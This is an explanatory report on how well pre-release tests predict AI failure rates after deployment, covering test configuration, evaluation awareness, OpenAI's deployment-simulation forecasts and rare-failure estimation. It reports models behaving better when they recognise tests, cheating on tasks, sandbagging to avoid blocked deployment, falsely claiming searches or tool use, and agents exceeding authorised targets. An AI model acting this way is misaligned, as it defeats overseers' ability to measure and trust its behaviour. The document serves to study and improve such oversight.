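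A new version can also lower the measured risk. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its product safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. If the 0% came from 100 independent trials, the true rate could still be about 3%.

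### Old evidence for new models

Some evidence takes so long to collect that the models tested are out of date by the time it is published. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the other group.

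The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish the sequence, but even for the models it tested, it sets only a loose upper limit on how much AI could help. If the two groups were about equal in size, four people finished in one and five in the other. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from a decrease of about ten percentage points to an increase of seven, which would have doubled the completion rate.

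The trial gives no upper limit for later models. A dominance argument would require the tested models to help a novice at least as much as the new ones do, but newer models are generally more capable. AISI found that they also gain more from larger budgets, although the evidence comes mainly from hacking and software. Users may also have become better at working with AI.

Researchers could try to connect the old trial's result to a new model by giving the old and new models the same written biology tests. If the new model scored no higher, the trial would be more relevant to it. Researchers would still have to show that written scores reflect how much a model helps someone working in a laboratory.

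### The effects compared with the coding company's limit

| Component | Comparison | Result | Measured risk or ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness to Provider Adapter | 62.7% to 99.9% | ability rose |
| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 on harmful chemistry requests, alone to five science scaffolds | 2% to between 2% and 72% | risk rose or stayed the same |
| Scoring rule | GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure to cheating counted as success | 11.3 to over 270 hours | ability rose |
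| Budget | best recent models on hacking tasks, 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | about 2 to 14 hours | ability rose |
| Tools | eight models, conversation to tool use | refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points | risk rose |
| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.5, safety rules to encouragement to use tools | 5% to 26% | risk rose |
| Instructions | DeepSeek V3.2, neutral prompt to encouragement to use tools | 79% to 50% | risk fell |
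| Fine-tuning | gpt-oss on questions about biological threats | 0% to above 20% | risk rose |
| Fine-tuning | gpt-oss on professional hacking exercises | within the margin of error | no clear change |
| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, exceeding the authorised target | 48% to 0% | risk fell |

The coding company can tolerate a failure rate of 2%, so its conclusion doesn't hold if the rate in use is more than four times the 0.5% it measured. Several changes in the table are more than fourfold, but they can't be applied directly to a rate of 0.5%, because a time horizon is not a failure rate and a rate that starts at 50% can at most double.

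Odds are easier to transfer between configurations if adding tools multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by the same factor whatever the starting rate, as in the regression that Järviniemi and colleagues used. In the results of Rodríguez and colleagues, going from conversation to tool use multiplied the odds that a model would not refuse by between 5 and 150 for six of the eight models, by about 4 for the seventh, and by about 3 for the eighth.

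A factor of four would use up the company's whole allowance, and even a factor of three would leave little of it. A factor of three would raise 0.5% to about 1.5%, but it would raise the company's upper confidence limit from 1.05% to about 3%.

These models were responding to harmful requests, whereas most of the company's customers will ask for ordinary code, so the company can't use the calculation to predict the assistant's failure rate. But the calculation shows that a fourfold rise would not be unusual when a model gains tools, so the company can't dismiss one as implausible.

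The effect of longer sessions is harder to judge, because they act partly as a larger budget. The assistant may finish more tasks, which would lower the failure rate, but it would also have more time to do damage. If each long run cost the $10 that AISI paid on average, testing both changes together on 1,000 tasks would cost about $10,000. The customers and web pages in the tests would still be imitations, and the assistant might behave differently if it recognised this.

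## What happens when the tested system can tell a test from real use?

If the coding assistant recognises a test and behaves more carefully because of it, the company will measure too low a failure rate, even if the test copies every tool, instruction and web page of the deployment. The pesticide and groundwater predictions failed mainly because the models left out something real. An AI model, unlike an aquifer, can react to signs that it is being tested.

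The signs that distinguish a test from real use are differences in the surroundings, so strictly speaking they belong to the configuration. But they are easy to leave off a list of risk factors, because a made-up company name or an unusually tidy task matters only if the system reacts to it.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators measure a car's exhaust emissions in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. This driving cycle is a proxy for the road. Using the same cycle for every car makes the results comparable, but it also lets manufacturers know exactly what a test looks like.

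Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software that detected emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emissions controls on only during testing and made them less effective in all normal driving. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. As quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the notice states that the software used inputs including barometric pressure and how long the engine had been running, and that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

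The cars met the standard for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted 10 to 40 times as much on the road, according to a note for the US Congress (Yacobucci, 2015). Yacobucci puts the number of cars at nearly half a million.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by fitting portable measuring equipment to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 and driving them. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, commissioned the study, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). The researchers drove set routes in California and took one car almost 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State (ICCT, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*). One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times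 as much nitrogen oxide as the US standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

These measurements showed that the laboratory result was not an upper limit for those cars, but they didn't show why, since hills and hard acceleration can also raise emissions above the laboratory level. In September 2015, after the EPA and California's regulator had demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted to a second engine calibration intended to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the higher emissions, because each test would have switched on the full emission controls.

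The EPA responded by telling manufacturers that it would add further tests to look for such software (NACS, *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions*, 2015). In Europe, officials had begun preparing road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, and most of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a European Commission working group that was adding road tests to the approval rules. Since September 2017, new types of car in the EU have had to pass a road test as well as the laboratory one. A road test is harder for software to recognise because traffic, weather and route vary, but software could still look for other signs, such as the extra weight of the measuring equipment.

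### Can AI models recognise a test?

An AI model can learn during training to recognise tests without any developer intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests. Researchers use "evaluation awareness" for both a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and its tendency to say so.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed AI models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best AUROC in that study as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts as an agent. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen record of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

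Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 newer models and 746 records, and chose up to five questions that worked best for each model. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

The experiment measures how well a model recognises a test when asked directly. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper limit on how well it would do so unprompted, provided that it answers honestly, which nobody has checked. Their examples of real use come from public collections and may not resemble a company's actual traffic. The style of the records also affected the scores. Every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations.

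Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of asking the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this for six downloadable models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They used a probe, a simple classifier applied to that activity, to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. At each model's best layer, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, the distinction was already present before fine-tuning.

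### Does the model say so?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some remark that the task looks like a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, tracked such remarks during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. In tests of whether the model behaves as people intend, the share of answers with such a remark rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, notes that this stage of training contained no tasks of that kind and came before any safety training. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

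A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. None of the six models that Heidari and colleagues examined hinted at awareness in more than 6.1% of its answers. The probe also couldn't predict which prompts would lead to such a hint, as the correlation never exceeded 0.19.

A model's remarks about being tested can also disappear during training. In one of OpenAI's test scenarios, the model is under pressure to falsify a log. Between the end of capability training and the released version of o3, the share of answers with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for the right reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about the test. The 0.7% is informative about real use if the first explanation is correct, but may not be if the second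 is.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

To measure the effect of awareness, researchers have to change what a model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same. The simplest way is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%.

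The work took a few days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have acted as an instruction to behave well. But Fable 5.2 may have suspected a trap in some runs without the line. If so, its cheating rate in real use would be above 34%.

The post also describes how a recognisable test can make a model look too good. On a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next best model, Opus 5.5, in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on a coding task that had exploitable flaws and was not built as a trap. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

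Telling a model that it is in deployment may not stop it from reacting as if it were being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model built to output a certain marker in response to tests. Telling this model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also evaluate a deployed model. Small differences in wording could therefore determine whether testers can switch off such a reaction.

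Researchers can also alter the model's internal activity, a method called steering. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. On this evidence, tests make models look safer than they are.

But steering may change more than a model's awareness of being tested. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and other sentences. When they held 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level, remarks about tests fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% of answers to at most 1.4%. In QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests fell too.

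It would be natural to conclude that the model had refused because it thought it was in a test. However, refusals also fell on questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention. With 30,000 neurons held, they dropped from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when the researchers held randomly chosen neurons instead. Feng and colleagues divided the overall fall in refusals into three parts:

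- The loss of the written remarks explained 4–10%.
- About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. These neurons do two jobs, and switching them off would reduce refusals even if the model's beliefs about testing had no effect.
- The remaining 39–47% is the most that unspoken awareness could explain.

In this model, awareness therefore accounts for at most about half of an effect that a simpler experiment would have attributed to it entirely.

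### The view that awareness changes little

Some researchers think the problem is smaller than these experiments suggest. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that spoken awareness has a limited effect on behaviour. It also cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues of the "compliance gap", the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it thinks it is being observed and when it doesn't. The gap exceeded 1% in only five of 25 models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that detecting tests and behaving differently are only weakly connected in downloadable models, though it studied the behaviour of only one model in depth.

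In OpenAI's data from the training of o3, the model's rate of misaligned actions fluctuated without a significant net change as it reasoned more about grading and oversight. But OpenAI states that awareness of being tested affected the rate of misaligned behaviour in the released version of o3.

These findings are compatible if the effect varies between models and tasks, so the coding company's assistant could resemble the five models that showed a gap. The results for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 also suggest that a model can react strongly to tests even if its predecessor hardly did.

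Developers report that evaluation awareness is common but say less about its effect. According to Heidari and colleagues, system cards from both OpenAI and Anthropic describe it, and an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one Anthropic model because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's automated reviewers, which can read the model's internal activity, judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or whether they became better or worse.

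Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model sometimes recognised a web search benchmark and decrypted its answers, which would inflate a capability score. A score that is too low is more dangerous for a claim that a model lacks an ability. In an OpenAI scenario where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, the released o3 took misaligned actions, such as deliberately answering badly, in 10.8% of runs, up from 1.7% at the end of capability training.

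### How recognition affects a bound

The coding company can work out how much its 0.5% failure rate would tell it if the assistant reacted to tests. Suppose that the tests match the deployment in every other respect, and let

- **d** be the share of test tasks that the assistant treats as a test,
- **f** be the share of real tasks that it mistakes for a test,
- **a** be its failure rate when it thinks it is in a test,
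- **b** be its failure rate when it thinks the task is real.

The failure rates in testing and in use are then

R(P) = d × a + (1 − d) × b

R(D) = f × a + (1 − f) × b

and subtracting the first from the second gives

R(D) − R(P) = (d − f) × (b − a)

The gap between behaviour in tests and in real use is the product of how well the assistant tells the two apart and how much its behaviour changes as a result. If either is zero, there is no gap. Volkswagen's cars almost always recognised a test and almost never mistook ordinary driving for one, so the gap between their test and road emissions was nearly the whole difference between the two calibrations.

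In the worst case, the assistant never fails when it thinks it is in a test. All the failures that the company measured then came from the tests it took for real tasks, and

R(D) = R(P) × (1 − f) / (1 − d)

This is the ratio of shares that applies when the mix of tasks changes, with "tasks that the assistant thinks are real" as the under-tested class. If the assistant mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, the result is:

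| Share of tests recognised (d) | Highest failure rate in use, if 0.5% in testing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 2.25% |
| 90% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 45% |
| 100% | about 90% |

More tests of the same kind would give a more precise value of R(P), but they wouldn't change d. If the assistant recognises every test, a million tests would provide no evidence about b, however precisely they measured a. If it recognises 90% of them, only one test in ten counts as evidence about real use, and the company doesn't know which tests those are.

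The detection experiments don't give d and f directly. If scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, and the model sets its threshold halfway between their centres, an AUROC of 0.89 corresponds to recognising about 81% of tests and mistaking 19% of real use for tests. The worst-case factor is then 4.2, which is above the fourfold rise that is the most the company can tolerate. An AUROC of 0.76 gives a factor of 2.2, which is above the 1.9 that the company can tolerate at the upper confidence limit. A model that becomes careful at the slightest suspicion would have a higher factor.

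The company could instead try to show that b − a is small, since the gap can't be larger than that however well the assistant recognises tests. The view that awareness changes little could support a bound in this way. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues requires similar evidence for its premise that the model behaves the same way in the test as in deployment. The company would run the same tasks with and without signs of a test and compare the failure rates. A difference of less than one percentage point might fit within its allowance, but Fable 5.1's four points would not. The comparison measures b only if the assistant believes that the tasks without signs of a test are real. If it recognises both sets as tests, the failure rates will match, and the company will wrongly conclude that awareness has no effect.

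The company could also lower d by making the tests harder to recognise. AISI did this when it examined whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research, using a scaffold that simulates a realistic deployment. The company would still need evidence that the assistant took the simulation for real use, and it would not be enough that the assistant never mentioned a test.

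## How well does a simulated deployment predict behaviour after release?

A developer can make its tests hard for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations. OpenAI does this with a method it calls Deployment Simulation, then compares the forecasts with the model's behaviour after release. These comparisons provide the record of gaps between test and use that an argument from measured discrepancy requires.

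### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces the method, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the technical details. It has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
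2. The new model writes the next reply in place of the old one.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. An AI grader measures how often each tracked kind of misbehaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast, and the researchers freeze it together with the grader's instructions.
5. After release, the same grader measures the rates in real conversations with the new model.

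The proxy configuration is the new model answering the old model's users. It covers a single reply, so it can't show how users adapt to the new model over a longer conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They left out business accounts, the API, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so their forecasts covered only part of how people use these models.

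Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it hides some errors. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools, the forecast and the rate measured after release are both half the true rate, so the forecast looks perfect.

### What the forecasts got right

Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate OpenAI later measured. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 category-release pairs.

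The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, and any method that gets this rough order right will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, while reusing the rates measured for GPT-5.2 as the prediction gives 0.87.

Simulated deployment did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are past conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. Among categories whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, simulated deployment predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the challenging prompts did so 54% of the time.

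Those percentages come from only 13 cases. The simulation was correct in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were ties, in which both the old and the new model had a failure rate of 0% on prompts about extremism. Without those three cases, the simulation was correct in 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 out of 10. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was correct in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation still looks better, but by a smaller margin than in the original percentages.

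The simulation got only one large change wrong. It forecast that the rate of disallowed sexual content in GPT-5.2 would fall by about a third, but the real rate rose by two thirds.

The audit step also had one success. GPT-5.1 had introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers found that auditing simulated conversations would have revealed this before release, but the behaviour was fairly common and they found it in hindsight.

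### The forecast that nothing changes

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for seven of the 20 categories.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
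| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

To compare the two methods, the researchers gave each forecast p a score based on how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were true. If K of N replies showed the misbehaviour, the score is

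−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The one-sided p-value was 0.66, which means that if neither method were better, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* offers two explanations. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change, and the simulation has its own bias, which matters most when the rates change little. The simulated forecast was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

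This is a fair account of the result, but it doesn't help much with a release decision, because nobody knows in advance which rates will change. A developer can, however, see beforehand which forecasts differ from the old rates. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from the GPT-5.2 rate by at least a factor of 1.5. The real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of these cases. In the other three (calculator hacking, fabricated facts and harassment), the rate was forecast to fall but rose.

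OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the researchers replaced the set they had registered before the release. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026 and the second on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic. The second set was blind, because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, but it used a version of the simulation that did not exist when OpenAI decided to release the model. The March forecasts did not clearly beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (p = 0.13).

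The researchers then found two mistakes in their analysis, and correcting each one made their method look worse. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much less accurate than it was. After the corrections, the simulation still predicted behaviour better than the challenging prompts did (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't count this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

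### Where the errors came from

Calculator hacking was 21 times as common after release as in the forecast. Such an error could occur because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for example in how its tools respond, or because the new model's users may bring different conversations than the old model's users did.

To separate these causes, the researchers ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own users. Call the rate in that simulation A. Then

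forecast / real rate = (A / real rate) × (forecast / A)

The first ratio compares the simulated environment with the real one on the same traffic. The second compares old traffic with new traffic in the same simulated environment.

The two errors can cancel, as errors in the pesticide models probably did. If the environment doubles a rate and the older conversations halve it, the forecast is correct. Fixing only the environment would then make the forecast too low.

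The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was using different software to generate the simulated replies than to serve ChatGPT, and they have since changed this.

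That is encouraging for OpenAI, because a developer can fix its own test environment more easily than it can predict its users. But the factor of 2.5 comes from two similar models in the same product. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* warns that the results are not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. The coding company is planning such a change by adding web access, which none of its existing sessions had.

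Traffic also changes while a model is in use. For a typical category, the rate varied more within a release than between releases, although changes to the system prompt may partly explain this. A forecast can therefore be right on average but too low for several weeks. The researchers think they could reduce this error by replaying only the most recent conversations.

### Can the model tell that the conversation is a replay?

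The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated ones. For ordinary evaluations, including coding benchmarks and tests for deceptive behaviour, the figure was at least 98.9%.

Given these numbers, the failure rate in use could be 86 times the rate measured in an ordinary evaluation in the worst case, where the model never fails when it believes it is being tested. For simulated conversations, the factor is almost exactly 1, so the model's recognising tests would add almost nothing to the margin.

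GPT-5.2's reasoning fits this result. In 0.12% of real conversations, it reasoned about how someone would grade or oversee it, compared with 62% to 76% of samples from the two groups of alignment tests. On this and the other measures of awareness, the rate in the simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

This evidence may not apply to later models. GPT-5.2 seems to have relied on obvious clues to detect evaluations, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Replayed conversations contain no more of these clues than real ones do, so a model that relies on them will treat both alike. A later model may be better at picking up on subtler differences, such as an unusual delay or a tool that never fails, and could then tell the two apart.

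### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat requires only text, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would also risk the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI therefore uses a second AI model to simulate the tools' responses. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, this model had the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. The study used about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff.

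To check realism, they showed another model a real and a simulated ending of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, where 50% would mean it was guessing. But they had improved the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge. In tests for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the judge was the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which chose the simulated ending 42% of the time. A stronger judge may be able to detect differences that an older one can't, and the sessions also differed, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the simulator got worse.

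A simulator has to reproduce details such as tool failures. In the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter reports that models tend to remark on being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. The researchers add that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. A simulation in which every tool works would therefore tend to understate the risk.

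OpenAI has made one rough check of these agent forecasts. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions at severity level 3 than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when staff began using the model. The increase was from a low rate, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had put at 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

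OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another simulation, with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models were tested under the same simulated conditions, so any bias that affects them equally does not affect the comparison. The result does not give an upper limit on how often Astra misbehaves when customers use it.

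### Who has checked the method?

All these comparisons of forecasts with outcomes come from OpenAI, which developed the method, owns the data and built the grader. The researchers published their failures as well as their successes, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because the conversations are private.

OpenAI has not kept a complete record of how its forecasts compared with real rates. By the time of GPT-5.6, it had changed the simulation too much to compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with the real rates, and it promises to prioritise such comparisons in future. It did measure how well the current simulation reproduces GPT-5.5's behaviour on GPT-5.5's own traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These medians exclude the effect of changes in traffic and don't show how large the worst error is.

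Outsiders can use public conversations instead of private data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to the WildChat collection in 2023 and 2024. Both work on the method at OpenAI, so they could compare the results with private data. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories related to agents and tools than in the others. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

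An organisation can also collect its own data on real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how AISI logged its staff's sessions with the coding assistant Claude Code and used them to test whether models can distinguish evaluations from deployment. This checks how realistic AISI's own tests are, but not how accurate OpenAI's forecasts are. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's greater attention to ordinary traffic, but he did not test its forecasting method either.

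### From a forecast to a bound

A forecast fails as an upper bound only when it is too low. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the GPT-5.4 forecast was too low in 12 of the 20 categories. Multiplying every forecast by four would have covered all the outcomes except calculator hacking, and multiplying by 21 would have covered that too.

If the next forecast were just like these 20, it would have a one in 21 chance of missing by more than the worst of them. A factor of 21 would then give a bound with about 95% confidence. But the 20 forecasts share one release and one simulation, so a single error in the simulation can affect many of them, and the next release may bring an error that affected none of them.

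Adding a margin of 0.2 percentage points to every forecast would have covered all 20 outcomes. The largest absolute shortfall was for fabricated facts, which occurred 195 more times per 100,000 replies than forecast.

Suppose the coding company simulates its deployment on a very large number of tasks and again finds a failure rate of 0.5%. Its limit is 2%, and the conclusion depends on which margin it borrows from OpenAI:

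| Margin | Upper limit | Below 2%? |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.2 points | 0.7% | yes |
| Multiply by 4 | 2% | just at the limit |
| Multiply by 21 | 10.5% | no |

The added margin is too generous to the company. None of OpenAI's 20 categories had a rate above 0.35%, so large absolute errors were unlikely. The factor of 21 may be too strict, because it comes from a very rare behaviour, and forecasts for common behaviours were better. In the four categories with a forecast above 100 per 100,000, the worst outcome was 2.5 times the forecast, which would give the company a limit of about 1.3%. But four cases are too few to support that limit with much confidence, and none of these margins accounts for the addition of web access.

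Some differences between a simulated deployment and the real one make a forecast more cautious. OpenAI notes that its GPT-5.5 forecasts for disallowed content count what the model writes before any filters act on it, so users should see less of it than forecast. But filters probably won't catch a subtle error in a customer's code, so a forecast of such errors wouldn't be cautious in this way.

### Failures too rare to appear

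A multiplicative margin is useless if the forecast is zero. OpenAI states that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000 messages, a behaviour with that frequency would appear once on average, but it would have a 37% chance of not appearing at all. Even if the simulation were perfect, finding no cases in that sample would give an upper limit of about 1 in 67,000 by the rule of three. A service that handled ten million messages a day could then have up to 150 failures a day.

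Finding an unknown kind of misbehaviour takes even more data. After the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred more often than about 1 in 35,000. This bound assumes that there are at most ten new kinds and that the audit never misses one that appears ten times. Because the audit used conversations with the deployed model, its result came too late to inform the release decision.

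Enlarging the sample is a slow way to find rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour. The highest probability found rises predictably as the number of tested queries grows. The paper extends this trend to forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested, though the forecasts depend on the trend continuing.

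In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate how often a model answers a query harmfully. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. For example, if the unsafe version answers a query harmfully 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 10,000 times less likely from the original model, the original model's rate of harmful answers is 0.002%. Measuring that rate directly would take hundreds of thousands of samples.

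Importance sampling finds rare answers to queries the researchers already have, but it doesn't supply new queries, so the coding company would still have to write its own hostile web pages.
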